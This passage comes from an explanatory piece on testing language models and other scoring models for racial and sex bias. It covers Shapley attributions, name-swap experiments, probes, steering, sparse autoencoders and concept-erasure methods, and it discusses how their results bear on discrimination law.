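The moral question remains, but part of it has a legal answer. Under *Bostock*, courts must hypothetically change the employee's sex and keep the rest the same, although the justices disagreed about what "the rest" included.

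### Sharing the credit between race and zip code

Most credit models take a table of numbers, and developers often examine them with feature-importance scores, which divide a model's output among its inputs. The best-known scores use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a team. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between an applicant's score and a reference score. For feature i out of n features,

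φᵢ = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in that set, and v(S) is the expected score when only those features are known. In effect, the software reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the score moves when feature i appears. With only race and zip code there are two orders, so

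φ(race) = ½·[v(race) − v(nothing)] + ½·[v(race and zip code) − v(zip code)]

The zip-code model from the invented town gives 100 points to applicants in North and 0 to applicants in South. Suppose it also receives race as an input but ignores it. The average score is 50, so for a Black applicant in South, the contributions assigned to zip code and race must add up to −50 points.

The model can't run with an input missing, so the software has to fill it in. It can draw the missing value at random from all applicants. Revealing that the applicant is Black then leaves the expected score at 50, so race gets 0 points. Revealing the zip code lowers the expected score to 0, so zip code gets −50.

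Alternatively, the software can draw the missing value only from applicants who have the same value for the known feature. Only 20% of Black applicants live in North, so revealing race lowers the expected score to 20. Race now gets ½·(20 − 50) + ½·(0 − 0) = −15 points, and zip code gets ½·(0 − 50) + ½·(0 − 20) = −35. Race therefore receives 30% of the credit in a model that does not use it. By the same arithmetic, a model that scored people only by race would give zip code 30% of the credit. If race and zip code were perfectly correlated, each would always get half, whichever one the model used.

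Drawing values from all applicants comes closer to measuring what the model relies on, because a feature the model ignores gets no credit. But it produces combinations that hardly exist, such as pregnant men, and the model's behaviour on them may be meaningless. A dishonest developer could also build a model that behaves differently on such combinations.

The choice of reference group can change the credit each feature gets even more. Suppose another model gives 50 points for being white and 50 for living in North, so a Black applicant in South scores 0. The table shows how that score is explained using different reference groups, with the missing values drawn from each group.

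| Reference group | Average score | Credit to race | Credit to zip code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50 | −25 | −25 |
| White applicants in South | 50 | −50 | 0 |
| Black applicants in North | 50 | 0 | −50 |

All three rows are correct. A lender that compared rejected Black applicants only with more successful Black applicants would report that race contributed nothing, although race accounts for half of the possible points. Anyone who presents Shapley values as evidence should therefore state the reference group and how the software filled in missing values.

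Most lenders don't include race as an input, so it doesn't appear in the scores for how much each input contributed. The lender can report zip code's contribution, but someone still has to work out whether zip code was a proxy for race.

### What can a clean result rule out?

If a model repeatedly accepts a file under one name and rejects it under another, the name caused the difference, whatever the written reasons or Shapley values suggest. A test that finds no difference is harder to interpret.

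Such a result means little unless the tester says how large an effect the test could have missed. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to some of their rankings to test whether their analysis would find them. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 places at 0.48, but could not reliably detect disparities of 0.05 or 0.10. They also decided in advance to look for a penalty of 0.067 places, the largest that the charity study had reported. After collecting more rankings, they could rule out a penalty that large for Black names in hiring. The smallest penalty they could detect was about twice that size in lending and three times that size in emergency medicine.

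The result also covers only the signals the tester changed. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that language models could recover ethnic and cultural background from invented Australian résumés without names. A name swap leaves those clues in place, so it can't show whether they affect decisions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a study in which dialect alone led to racist decisions.

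A test that changes only one input can also miss effects that pass through other inputs, as in the zip-code model. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, give the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 34% of the women, but within each department the rates were about the same. A model that copied each department's decisions would pass a test that changed only the applicant's sex, but someone would still have to decide whether applicants' choice of department justified the overall gap.

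Finally, Datta and colleagues' two programs would get identical results in every test described here, although only one reconstructs race while computing its answer. An auditor has to examine the programs' internal computations to tell them apart.

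## Does a model that encodes race or sex also use it?

Anyone who has a model's weights can record its activations while it processes an application. Researchers have done this with Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and other models whose weights are public, and they often find that the activations encode the applicant's race or sex. Finding out whether the model's decisions depend on that information requires a different kind of experiment.

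### Predicting race from activations

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. The researcher runs many applications through the model, saves the activations at one layer as a list of numbers, h, and trains the probe to predict each applicant's group:

predict group 1 if w·h + b > 0

Here w·h is a weighted sum of the activations and b is a constant. If the probe predicts race well on applications it was not trained on, the layer encodes race.

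A successful probe does not show that the model uses the property it detects, because the probe is not part of the model. The invented town's idle model encodes race without using it, and language models can do the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that later layers may never use a property that a probe detects. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains that a good probe shows that a concept can be decoded from a layer, while editing the activations can show that a particular edit changes the output under the tested conditions. Neither result proves that the researcher has found the mechanism the model normally uses.

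A very accurate probe can even point to the wrong part of the activations. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, showed this with people's birth years, which Llama-2-7B encodes and uses. They gave the model 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and trained probes to predict the year from its activations. They then took the activations for one person, h, and replaced only the part along the probe's direction with the value for another person, h₂:

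h′ = h + (v·h₂ − v·h)·v

The direction v is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1. If the model uses v to work out the birth year, this swap should move its answer toward the second person's decade.

| Direction | Error in predicting the year | Error in moving the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 13.7 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with a penalty on large weights | 0.25 | 7.1 |
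| Direction chosen for its effect on the answer | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The ordinary probe predicted the year best, but swapping along its direction had no more effect than doing nothing. To explain this, Emneby and colleagues re-expressed the activations as uncorrelated directions. The probe's weight on each one is then

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the size of the penalty and n the number of prompts. An ordinary probe has no penalty, so λ is 0. If the activations hardly vary in some direction, the probe divides by almost nothing and gives that direction an enormous weight, even if its covariance with the birth year is due to chance. Some of the ordinary probe's accuracy was probably overfitting, since the researchers measured it on the prompts they had used for training. But they found the same failure in a tiny network on which they could test every possible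 input up to a certain length, so sampling error cannot be the whole explanation.

A probe can also miss information that the model encodes. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) describes an auditor whose probe perfectly separates sentences such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". On realistic text, where about seven in ten sentences give no clue to anyone's sex, the probe's AUC falls to 0.70. On a hundred sentences with even fewer clues, it falls to 0.55, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the clues are unmistakable, the paper's formula gives a maximum AUC of 1 − (1 − α)²/2, where α is the share of texts that contain a clue. With α = 0.3, the maximum is about 0.76, however strongly the model encodes sex, because AUC compares pairs of texts and the probe does no better than chance when neither text in a pair has a clue.

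### Adding race to the activations

A simpler way to find a direction for race is the difference in means:

μ = average h for Black names − average h for white names

Steering adds a multiple of this vector to the activations and lets the model finish its computation:

h′ = h + α·μ

At α = 1, steering moves an application with a white name by the average difference between the two groups. A negative α moves it the other way.

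Because steering is an intervention, it can provide causal evidence, but the evidence depends on what the researcher changes the activations to. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, define the effect of an internal quantity z as

effect = m(z = z₁) − m(do(z = z₂))

where m measures the output, z₁ is the value z takes naturally and z₂ is the value the researcher sets. To find out whether a model relies on race, z₂ should be a value that z would take for a similar applicant of another race.

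*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* shows why this matters. It subtracts the average activations for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" from those for sentences by self-described experts. Steering against this expertise vector cut the share of candidates hired from 78% to 53% in Gemma-2-9B and from 95% to 41% in Llama-3-8B. In a separate task, stating a different race or sex in the prompt moved the activations along the expertise vector in some models, but hardly changed how complex their answers were. (The paper's introduction says that changing demographic information significantly changes this measure, but one of its captions reports no significant differences by race or gender.)

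The two findings together don't show that race affects hiring through perceived expertise, because race may shift the activations only slightly and it may take a large shift to change a hiring decision.

### Fifteen hundred pairs of mortgage applications

Tripathy and Buckmann, researchers at the Bank of England, studied both decisions and activations in their mortgage experiment. They used 1,500 pairs of applications, each with one of 15 Black names on one application and one of 15 white names on the other. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, county, loan amount and ratio of loan to property value. Gemma-3-12B approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Of the 22 decisions that changed with the name, 12 favoured the white name and 10 the Black name, a difference consistent with chance (McNemar's test, p = 0.83). A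 95% confidence interval for the difference in approval rates, calculated from these counts, runs from about 0.5 percentage points in favour of Black names to 0.7 in favour of white names. The model's confidence, which could have revealed a preference too weak to change decisions, didn't differ significantly either.

The activations did differ. The length of μ rose from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Part of this rise probably came from activations growing overall, since μ was about 1% of their size both in the middle of the network and near its end.

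The researchers then steered the model on 100 pairs, using values of α from 5 to 40. Before steering, Gemma approved 32 of the applications with white names and 31 of those with Black names.

| Name and original decision | Direction of steering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| White, approved | Toward Black names | Nearly all became denials at α = 40 in layers 18 to 24 |
| Black, approved | Toward white names | Few changes |
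| White, denied | Toward Black names | Few changes |
| Black, denied | Toward white names | Few changes |

Steering in the early and late layers had little effect. But Tripathy and Buckmann reversed all 32 approvals by taking μ from layer 46 and adding it at layer 24 with α = 10. They concluded that the late layers still carry racial information that could affect the decision, but that the model has learned not to use it there.

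As a placebo, they repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group. The difference vectors were much shorter, and steering with them reversed far fewer approvals.

Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B also treated the two groups of names alike, and the difference in their activations also grew from layer to layer. In Qwen, steering worked best on applications with Black names, the opposite of Gemma, and in later layers. Llama gave no reliable reversals. In the layers where steering had an effect, the two permitted answers together received less than half the probability, which suggests that steering had disrupted the model in general.

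### Forty times the natural difference

The name swap already tested the effect of changing the activations in every layer by a realistic amount, and it altered only 22 of 1,500 decisions. Even those 22 may not be due to race, since the study does not report how many decisions change when one white name replaces another.

Steering at α = 40 is a very different test. Since μ is about 1% of the size of the activations, the added vector is about 40% of their size. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), which also edits the activations of a Gemma 3 model, uses cosine similarity to check that its edits stay within the normal range. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In the paper's task, 90% of natural pairs of activations had a similarity between 0.997 and 1, and the edits kept the similarity above 0.99. Adding a vector 40% as long as the activations,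 at right angles to them, would reduce the similarity to about 0.93.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common ways of editing activations, including those based on differences in means, push the activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the change, but it can also switch on parts of the network that never affect ordinary decisions.

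A small change to the idle model shows how. Let z be 0 for applicants in North and 1 for applicants in South, and suppose the model now computes

score = income points − max(0, z − 10)

and approves anyone with a positive score. No applicant has a z above 1, so the last term is always 0 and the model decides by income alone. A researcher who adds 40 to z subtracts at least 30 points, and the model refuses everyone with fewer points than that. Subtracting 40 from z does nothing. This model would give the same pattern as Gemma, with equal treatment on ordinary applications and a large response to steering in one direction only.

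That doesn't prove that Gemma works this way, because denied applicants may have been too far below the threshold for steering to get them approved. But the experiment can't rule out the possibility, so it establishes only latent reliance, meaning that the decision would respond to race if the activations took values that ordinary applications don't produce. Actual reliance means that the decision responds to the differences that real applications produce.

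The placebo doesn't settle whether the steering effect was specific to race, because its vectors were shorter than the racial ones. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found in other tasks that longer steering vectors had stronger effects, and that making the vectors equally long removed much of the difference. Length may also explain the strong effect of the layer-46 vector, since μ was longer in the late layers. A better placebo would take the difference between two white names, or a random vector, and scale it to the length of the racial vector.

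Some evidence suggests that the direction of steering mattered too. Steering approved applications with Black names toward white names caused few denials, even though the vector was the same length. If large edits had simply broken Gemma, steering in either direction should have caused many denials. However, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that the same vector can work on average but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on individual inputs.

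### Models that do rely on race

Some models treat applicants differently by race without any steering. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) gave two small models profiles of invented applicants with randomly chosen qualifications and names that suggested a race. Gemma 2B admitted 26% more white than Black applicants to university, a gap of about 15 percentage points. LLaMA 3.2 3B hired 60% more Asian than white applicants. The paired inputs showed that the models relied on race, and the researchers then examined the activations to find where in the model that reliance arose.

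Nguyen and Tan searched for a subspace (a group of directions) that carried information about race. For each pair of applicants, they replaced one applicant's values in the subspace with the other's and checked whether the model's decision matched the one it gave when they changed the name instead. It did in 74% to 85% of cases. Unlike steering at α = 40, this method uses values taken from real inputs. When they gave every applicant the average values in the subspace, Gemma's bias fell by 37% to 57%, which suggests that the model was using at least some of that information.

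The subspace took up 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, so it probably contained more than race. The subspace found for admissions helped reduce bias in hiring, but it could fail when the researchers changed the format of the admissions prompt or stated the applicant's race outright.

Even a swap of natural values can mislead if the researcher chose the direction for its effect on the output. Suppose the activations differ by race along direction u₁, which later layers ignore, and the decision depends on direction u₂, which never varies. A search might settle on the direction halfway between them, v = (u₁ + u₂)/√2. If two applicants differ by d along u₁, swapping their values along v changes the activations by

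(d/2)·(u₁ + u₂)

The swap moves u₂ by d/2, which no real application would do. The decision changes, and race appears to be the cause. Makelov and colleagues described this illusion in 2024, and Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) explains that swapping the entire set of activations avoids the illusion, because u₂ is the same for both applicants.

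### Searching without a label

Probes and steering start with a feature that the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without being told what to find. It turns each set of activations, h, into a much longer list of numbers, z, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h as a sum:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a fixed direction and b is a constant. Training minimizes

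‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

so it rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalizes using many directions at once. People, or another language model, then read the texts on which each z is highest and suggest a label for it, such as "mentions of Black identity".

Tripathy and Buckmann applied ready-made sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 directions each to four layers of Gemma. They ranked the directions by how much their activity differed between Black and white names, but the top-ranked directions had no recognizable connection to race. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that the model spreads racial information over many directions, or that the autoencoders were too small to isolate it.

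Ahsan and Wallace (2025) did find race with the method. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* ran hospital discharge notes through two Gemma-2 models. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race, but a single direction distinguished Black from white patients with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. It was active on "African American", cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Steering with it raised the share of patients the models judged likely to become belligerent by 51 and 80 percentage points, and none of the models' written reasons mentioned race. A corresponding direction for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points. But the increase may not be due to race alone, because a direction that is active on gunshot wounds may also add the idea of violence.

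Another of their experiments comes closer to testing reliance, because it removes something the model had computed for itself instead of adding an exaggerated amount. When they asked the smaller model to invent patients who abused cocaine, 88% of the patients were Black, compared with 46% when they switched the direction off. On more realistic clinical tasks, switching it off did not reliably reduce bias.

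Failing to find a race direction with a sparse autoencoder is weak evidence that the model has none. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare. Each type reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%. On a real model, autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to random starting points scored nearly as well as normal ones on standard tests (0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, for example). So even if a direction has a plausible label, the model may not use it.

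In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests. Probes trained on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations also did worse than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoders had discarded relevant information. The team made research on autoencoders a lower priority but kept using them to debug datasets. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that such failures concern concepts the researcher already had in mind, and that autoencoders remain useful for discovering unexpected ones, including in fairness audits. An auditor could use them to decide which features to vary in the next paired-input test.

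### Why worry about a link the model isn't using?

Tripathy and Buckmann argue that a latent link matters because the model has suppressed the racial information without removing it, and the suppression could fail in conditions that an audit of ordinary decisions doesn't cover. They found that deliberate tampering could undo the equal treatment. They therefore want auditors to test activations as well as outputs, and suggest that regulators could require developers to show that adding a demographic difference vector doesn't systematically change decisions.

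The tampering result is good evidence that equal treatment can be fragile. It is weaker evidence that the difference Tripathy and Buckmann measured in the activations causes this fragility, because any model that can read a name could be altered to discriminate by it. To test that connection, they propose comparing many models in future research to see whether those with stronger latent links are easier to tamper with.

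Their suggested requirement would also need a limit on steering strength. At α = 40, a developer could fail the test because of a pathway that no real application activates. At α = 1, the test would be close to changing the name, which an auditor can do without access to the weights. The most informative strengths lie in between, up to the largest differences that real applications produce, so an auditor would have to measure that range first.

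## Can a forbidden feature be removed from inside a model?

A developer who finds that a model relies on race can try to delete race from its activations and leave everything else in place. Researchers call this concept erasure. It could serve as a remedy, because later layers can't use information that never reaches them. It can also test whether a model relies on a concept, since the model was using the concept if deleting it changes the model's decisions. Elazar and colleagues introduced this test in 2021 as "amnesic probing".

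The test is reliable only if the edit removes all information about race and nothing else. Decisions may change only because the edit also removed information about work experience, or they may stay the same, even though the model relies on race, because the edit left traces of it behind. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also points out that such experiments can show whether a model uses a concept but not how.

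### Making the averages equal

In iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an early method from 2020, the researcher trains a linear probe to predict the attribute, deletes the probe's direction from the activations, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until the probes fail. This can destroy a lot of the information in the activations. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, used INLP to erase part-of-speech information from BERT, an older language model with 768 numbers per token. Twenty rounds removed 360 dimensions, and a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common category. Their own method, also called LEACE, removed 17 dimensions.

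LEACE relies on the theorem that a linear predictor can do better than a constant guess at predicting the group if and only if the groups' average activations differ. A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average activations. If those averages are the same for every group, so is the predictor's average output, and variation around that output can't reduce the error under the convex measures of error that developers normally use in training. If the averages differ, a linear probe can use the difference to predict the group.

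For two groups, the edit is

h′ = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − m) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]·δ

where δ is the difference between the group averages, m is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. Of all linear edits that make the averages equal, this one changes the activations least.

An edit that removes more than the target feature can exaggerate how much a model relies on that feature. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA-7B, and its error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Deleting the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69, so the increase came from losing the grammatical information. But another erasure method raised the error to 3.24, and researchers who had used only that method would have overestimated how much the model relied on grammar.

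### Traces that survive

Suppose an activation is −1 for half of one group, +1 for the other half, and 0 for everyone in a second group. Both groups average 0, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing. But squaring the activation gives 1 for everyone in the first group and 0 for everyone in the second, and a neural network can easily learn to do something similar.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured such traces in four image models. They used LEACE to erase attributes such as high cheekbones from the models' activations on photographs of celebrities. On new photographs, linear probes recovered the attributes with an average AUC of only 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

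Even when linear erasure works as guaranteed, it can remove the signal for the outcome or make a model treat the groups differently. Suppose 80% of one group and 40% of another repay their loans, and a lender's score is on average d points higher for people who repay than for people who default. If group membership made no difference among people with the same outcome, the groups' overall averages would differ by (0.8 − 0.4)·d, or 0.4d. Erasure forces that difference to zero. Either d becomes zero and the average score no longer distinguishes people who repay from people who default, or the score has to treat people with the same outcome differently depending on their group. If d is the same in both groups, members of the group that repays more must score on average 0.4d lower than members of the other group with the same outcome. He et al. prove more generally that when the attribute and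 the outcome are associated, no edit can equalize the groups' averages both overall and within each outcome while keeping a linear signal for the outcome.

In 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, He and colleagues found the same conflict. They tried to hide whether a patient had a chest tube while preserving the signs of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with such tubes. LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. Yet someone who knew the diagnosis could detect the tube with an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before the edit. A common audit would have missed this, because a linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE always scores 0.5. When they instead equalized the averages within each diagnosis, the classifier kept an AUC of 0.865 and the tube was no easier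 to detect than after LEACE.

Differences within outcomes may also explain why retraining can bring a bias back. Belrose and colleagues erased sex from BERT's activations for short biographies, then used a classifier to predict each person's profession. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier got their profession right fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The gap rose to 0.158 after they retrained the classifier on the edited activations.

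### Moving everyone to the midpoint

Affine concept editing, which Marshall and colleagues introduced for language models, gives every applicant the same value along a single direction. For race, it works as follows:

1. Average the activations for texts about white people, r₁, and for texts about Black people, r₂.
2. Subtract r₂ from r₁ and scale the result to length 1. This is the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint b = ½(⟨r₁, u⟩ + ⟨r₂, u⟩), where ⟨r, u⟩ is how far r extends along u.
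4. Replace each new activation v with v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

For example, suppose a model has two activations, with average vectors r₁ = (8, 9) and r₂ = (2, 1). Their difference is (6, 8), and dividing it by its length, 10, gives the unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 12 and 2 along u, so their midpoint is b = 7.

| | Before | Position along u | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| White average | (8, 9) | 12 | (5, 5) |
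| Black average | (2, 1) | 2 | (5, 5) |
| Applicant 1 | (10, 5) | 10 | (8.2, 2.6) |
| Applicant 2 | (5, 0) | 3 | (7.4, 3.2) |

The two averages are now equal, and every applicant has a value of 7 along u. Differences at right angles to u are unchanged. But if later layers use the first number as a measure of experience, the edit shrinks applicant 1's lead from 5 to 0.8, because part of the difference in experience lay along u.

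Choosing the midpoint also matters because deleting the direction (setting b to 0) would move both averages to (0.8, −0.6), far from where the model's activations normally lie. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this deletion is a special case of LEACE, for activations that average zero and vary equally and independently in every direction.

The edit doesn't use the applicant's own race, but finding u requires examples labelled by race, so it raises the same legal doubts as other methods that use race only in development.

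### What happened when the prompt named the employer

Karvonen and Marks (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025) applied this edit to models that screened résumés for IT jobs. They varied only the candidate's name and pronouns, and included one of four instructions against bias in each prompt. One instruction explicitly forbade both favouring and harming historically disadvantaged groups.

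With simple prompts, the instructions seemed to work, and gaps in interview rates stayed below about 2 percentage points. Then the researchers added details a real employer might include, such as its name, the job's location and text about company culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Gaps across the study reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Under *Ames*, a rejected white man could challenge such a gap on the same terms as anyone else.

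Removing the passages in Meta's text that praised diversity left gaps of similar size. The racial gap disappeared when the researchers asked the three commercial models for brief reasoning, but returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gemma-3-12B, which treated Black and white names alike in the Bank of England researchers' mortgage test, was among the models that became biased here. Finding no bias with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model will be unbiased with another.

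Instructions can also backfire. When Nguyen and Tan told Gemma 2B not to discriminate in hiring, their measure of its racial bias rose by 137%. Four other wordings led the model to reject every applicant.

Removing names didn't solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks anonymized the résumés and added one line about membership of a college's alumni technology network. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. A college also signals other things, such as prestige, so this gap alone doesn't prove the models inferred race.

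The edit worked much better than the instructions. The researchers found directions for race and gender in a separate set of invented scenarios, then applied the edit at every layer and every token. The remaining gaps were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5 points. The edit also shrank the college gap, even though its race direction came from scenarios that signalled race through names. This result is the study's best evidence that the models were responding to race in the college test.

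Karvonen and Marks could edit only the four models whose weights were public. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, to measure how much general ability the models lost.

| Model | MMLU score, before and after | Candidates accepted with realistic prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% and 79.8% | 39.7% and 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% and 75.2% | 79.6% and 79.3% |
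| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% and 76.2% | 83.1% and 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% and 69.5% | 53.5% and 67.0% |

With simple prompts, acceptance rates moved by at most 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes in the table mainly to the correction of bias, but that probably doesn't fully explain the change in Gemma-3 12B. If the edit had raised everyone to the rate of the most favoured candidates, Black women, the average would have risen by about half the racial gap plus half the gender gap. Even with both gaps at 12 points, the average would have risen by 12 points, but it rose by 13.5. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient in general.

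The edit also lacks LEACE's guarantee. Karvonen and Marks divided each coordinate of the difference between the averages by its standard deviation, then scaled the result to length 1 to get u. The division reduced the damage to the Gemma-3 models, but it also means that u doesn't point exactly along the difference, so some of the difference can survive. Their evidence that the edit works is the size of the remaining gaps, and it covers only the situations they tested.

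### Asking a person what is relevant

All these methods require the developer to name the forbidden feature in advance. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) introduced SHIFT, in which a person instead looks at the features a classifier uses and decides which ones it should use.

The researchers trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so sex predicted the label perfectly, and no test on similar data could have shown that it was the wrong thing to learn. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found the 67 internal features that contributed most to the classifier's accuracy. For each one, they looked at the texts where it was most active and the words it made more likely. They then switched off the 55 features they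 judged irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted language associated with women, and tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches sex | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
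| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining on the same lopsided data, the edited classifier did nearly as well as one trained on balanced data. Of the methods in this section, SHIFT comes closest to addressing the legal question of whether a feature has a proper bearing on the decision. A person can reject a feature that has none even if it predicts perfectly, just as the Supreme Court rejected sex as a predictor of lifespan in *Manhart*. But the demonstration was small, and the researchers judged the features themselves on a task with an obvious answer. A person also can't judge information that the autoencoders fail to capture.

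Later work kept SHIFT's procedure but mostly did without a person to judge which features were relevant. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into a benchmark with a language model as the judge. Autoencoders' scores with and without the judge's filter had a correlation of 0.81, so the benchmark could largely do without any judgement of relevance. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) chose features by how much they helped to predict sex on balanced data, although SHIFT was designed not to need balanced data. By 2026 a score derived from SHIFT was one of the standard scores for comparing autoencoders, as in *Aligned Training* (2026).

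Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, train models to predict from hospital discharge notes whether a patient will die within 30 days. A language model labels each internal feature three times. If every label describes the feature as reflecting formatting or the removal of patients' details, and not mortality, the software suppresses it while the rest of the model trains. This raised the AUC in all four main versions built on one medical language model, for example from 0.832 to 0.858, but slightly lowered it in three of the four built on another.

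The three labels agreed for 83% to 93% of features, depending on the question and the version. But all three came from the same model, so they can agree and still be wrong, and Mu and Chen acknowledge that clinicians should check them. The judge's question has also changed to whether a feature is related to mortality, and race may well be. The software suppresses only artifacts of the text, so it would leave a feature for race in place.

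### What else does the edit change?

An edit can eliminate measured bias by making the model useless. When Nguyen and Tan deleted the 500 dimensions they had linked to race in Gemma 2B's admissions decisions, their measure of bias fell by 81%. A similar deletion in hiring made the model reject everyone, which reduced the measure to zero. Deleting 500 random dimensions also made the model reject everyone in both tasks, so the hiring result was not evidence that the model had relied on race.

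Averaging those dimensions across applicants worked better, but it cut the average acceptance rate from 41% to 4% when Nguyen and Tan presented the application as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph. The bias measure fell by two-thirds, mainly because there were too few acceptances for large disparities. Karvonen and Marks had much better results when they moved from invented scenarios to real résumés. They used larger models and edited one direction per attribute in every layer, while Nguyen and Tan edited hundreds of dimensions in one layer. Neither study shows which of these differences mattered.

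Even on the original admissions prompt, averaging overcorrected. Gemma admitted 62% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants before the edit, and 57.5% and 63% afterwards. The gap shrank by more than half, but it now disadvantaged white applicants.

Removing bias from a model usually removes some useful information too. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) edited the output of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to reduce gender imbalance in searches of celebrity photographs. Their strongest edit reduced the imbalance by 69% but lowered the AUC for hair colour in the worst-served group from 0.755 to 0.629. A milder version kept the AUC at 0.752 but reduced the imbalance by only 30%.

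Bărbălau and colleagues also warn of a "whac-a-mole" problem, in which reducing one bias amplifies another, and say their method doesn't address it. He and colleagues found a related effect in the chest X-rays. They tested an edit that other researchers had proposed for removing protected attributes from medical images. The edit subtracts the average difference between groups from each image's activations. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it made a small neural network better at detecting the chest tube than it had been before any edit, raising AUC by 0.07 to 0.14. The subtraction also removed the part of the difference that came from the diagnosis, which marked patients with a tube in a new way.

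### If the gap closes

Suppose a developer edits a direction inside a résumé screener and the racial gap disappears. If acceptance rates stay reasonable and an equally large edit to a random direction leaves the gap in place, the developer has good evidence that the model's response to race depended on the edited direction. The paired-input test had already shown that the model relied on race, so the developer mainly learns from the edit where in the model this happened.

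The developer still has to show that individual decisions no longer depend on race, by again counting how many flip when the name changes. The new test should use the prompts the employer will use and, like the college test, include signals of race that were not used to find u. It should also cover sex, age and other protected attributes, in case the edit has widened one of those gaps. The developer has to repeat these tests after any retraining.

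The edited model is also a new selection procedure. Gemma-3 12B accepted a quarter more candidates after the edit, but the study doesn't show whether they were the right ones, because MMLU measures exam knowledge and the résumés came with no record of later job performance. To learn whether the edit removed information about ability along with race, an employer would have to compare the edited model's choices with how the people it selected performed on the job.

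## Which legal questions can these tests answer?

A court breaks a discrimination claim into elements, such as causation or intent, and each side has to prove some of them. A test of a model is useful in court if its result bears on one of these elements. No test bears on all of them, and the best evidence for some comes from repayment records or office emails.

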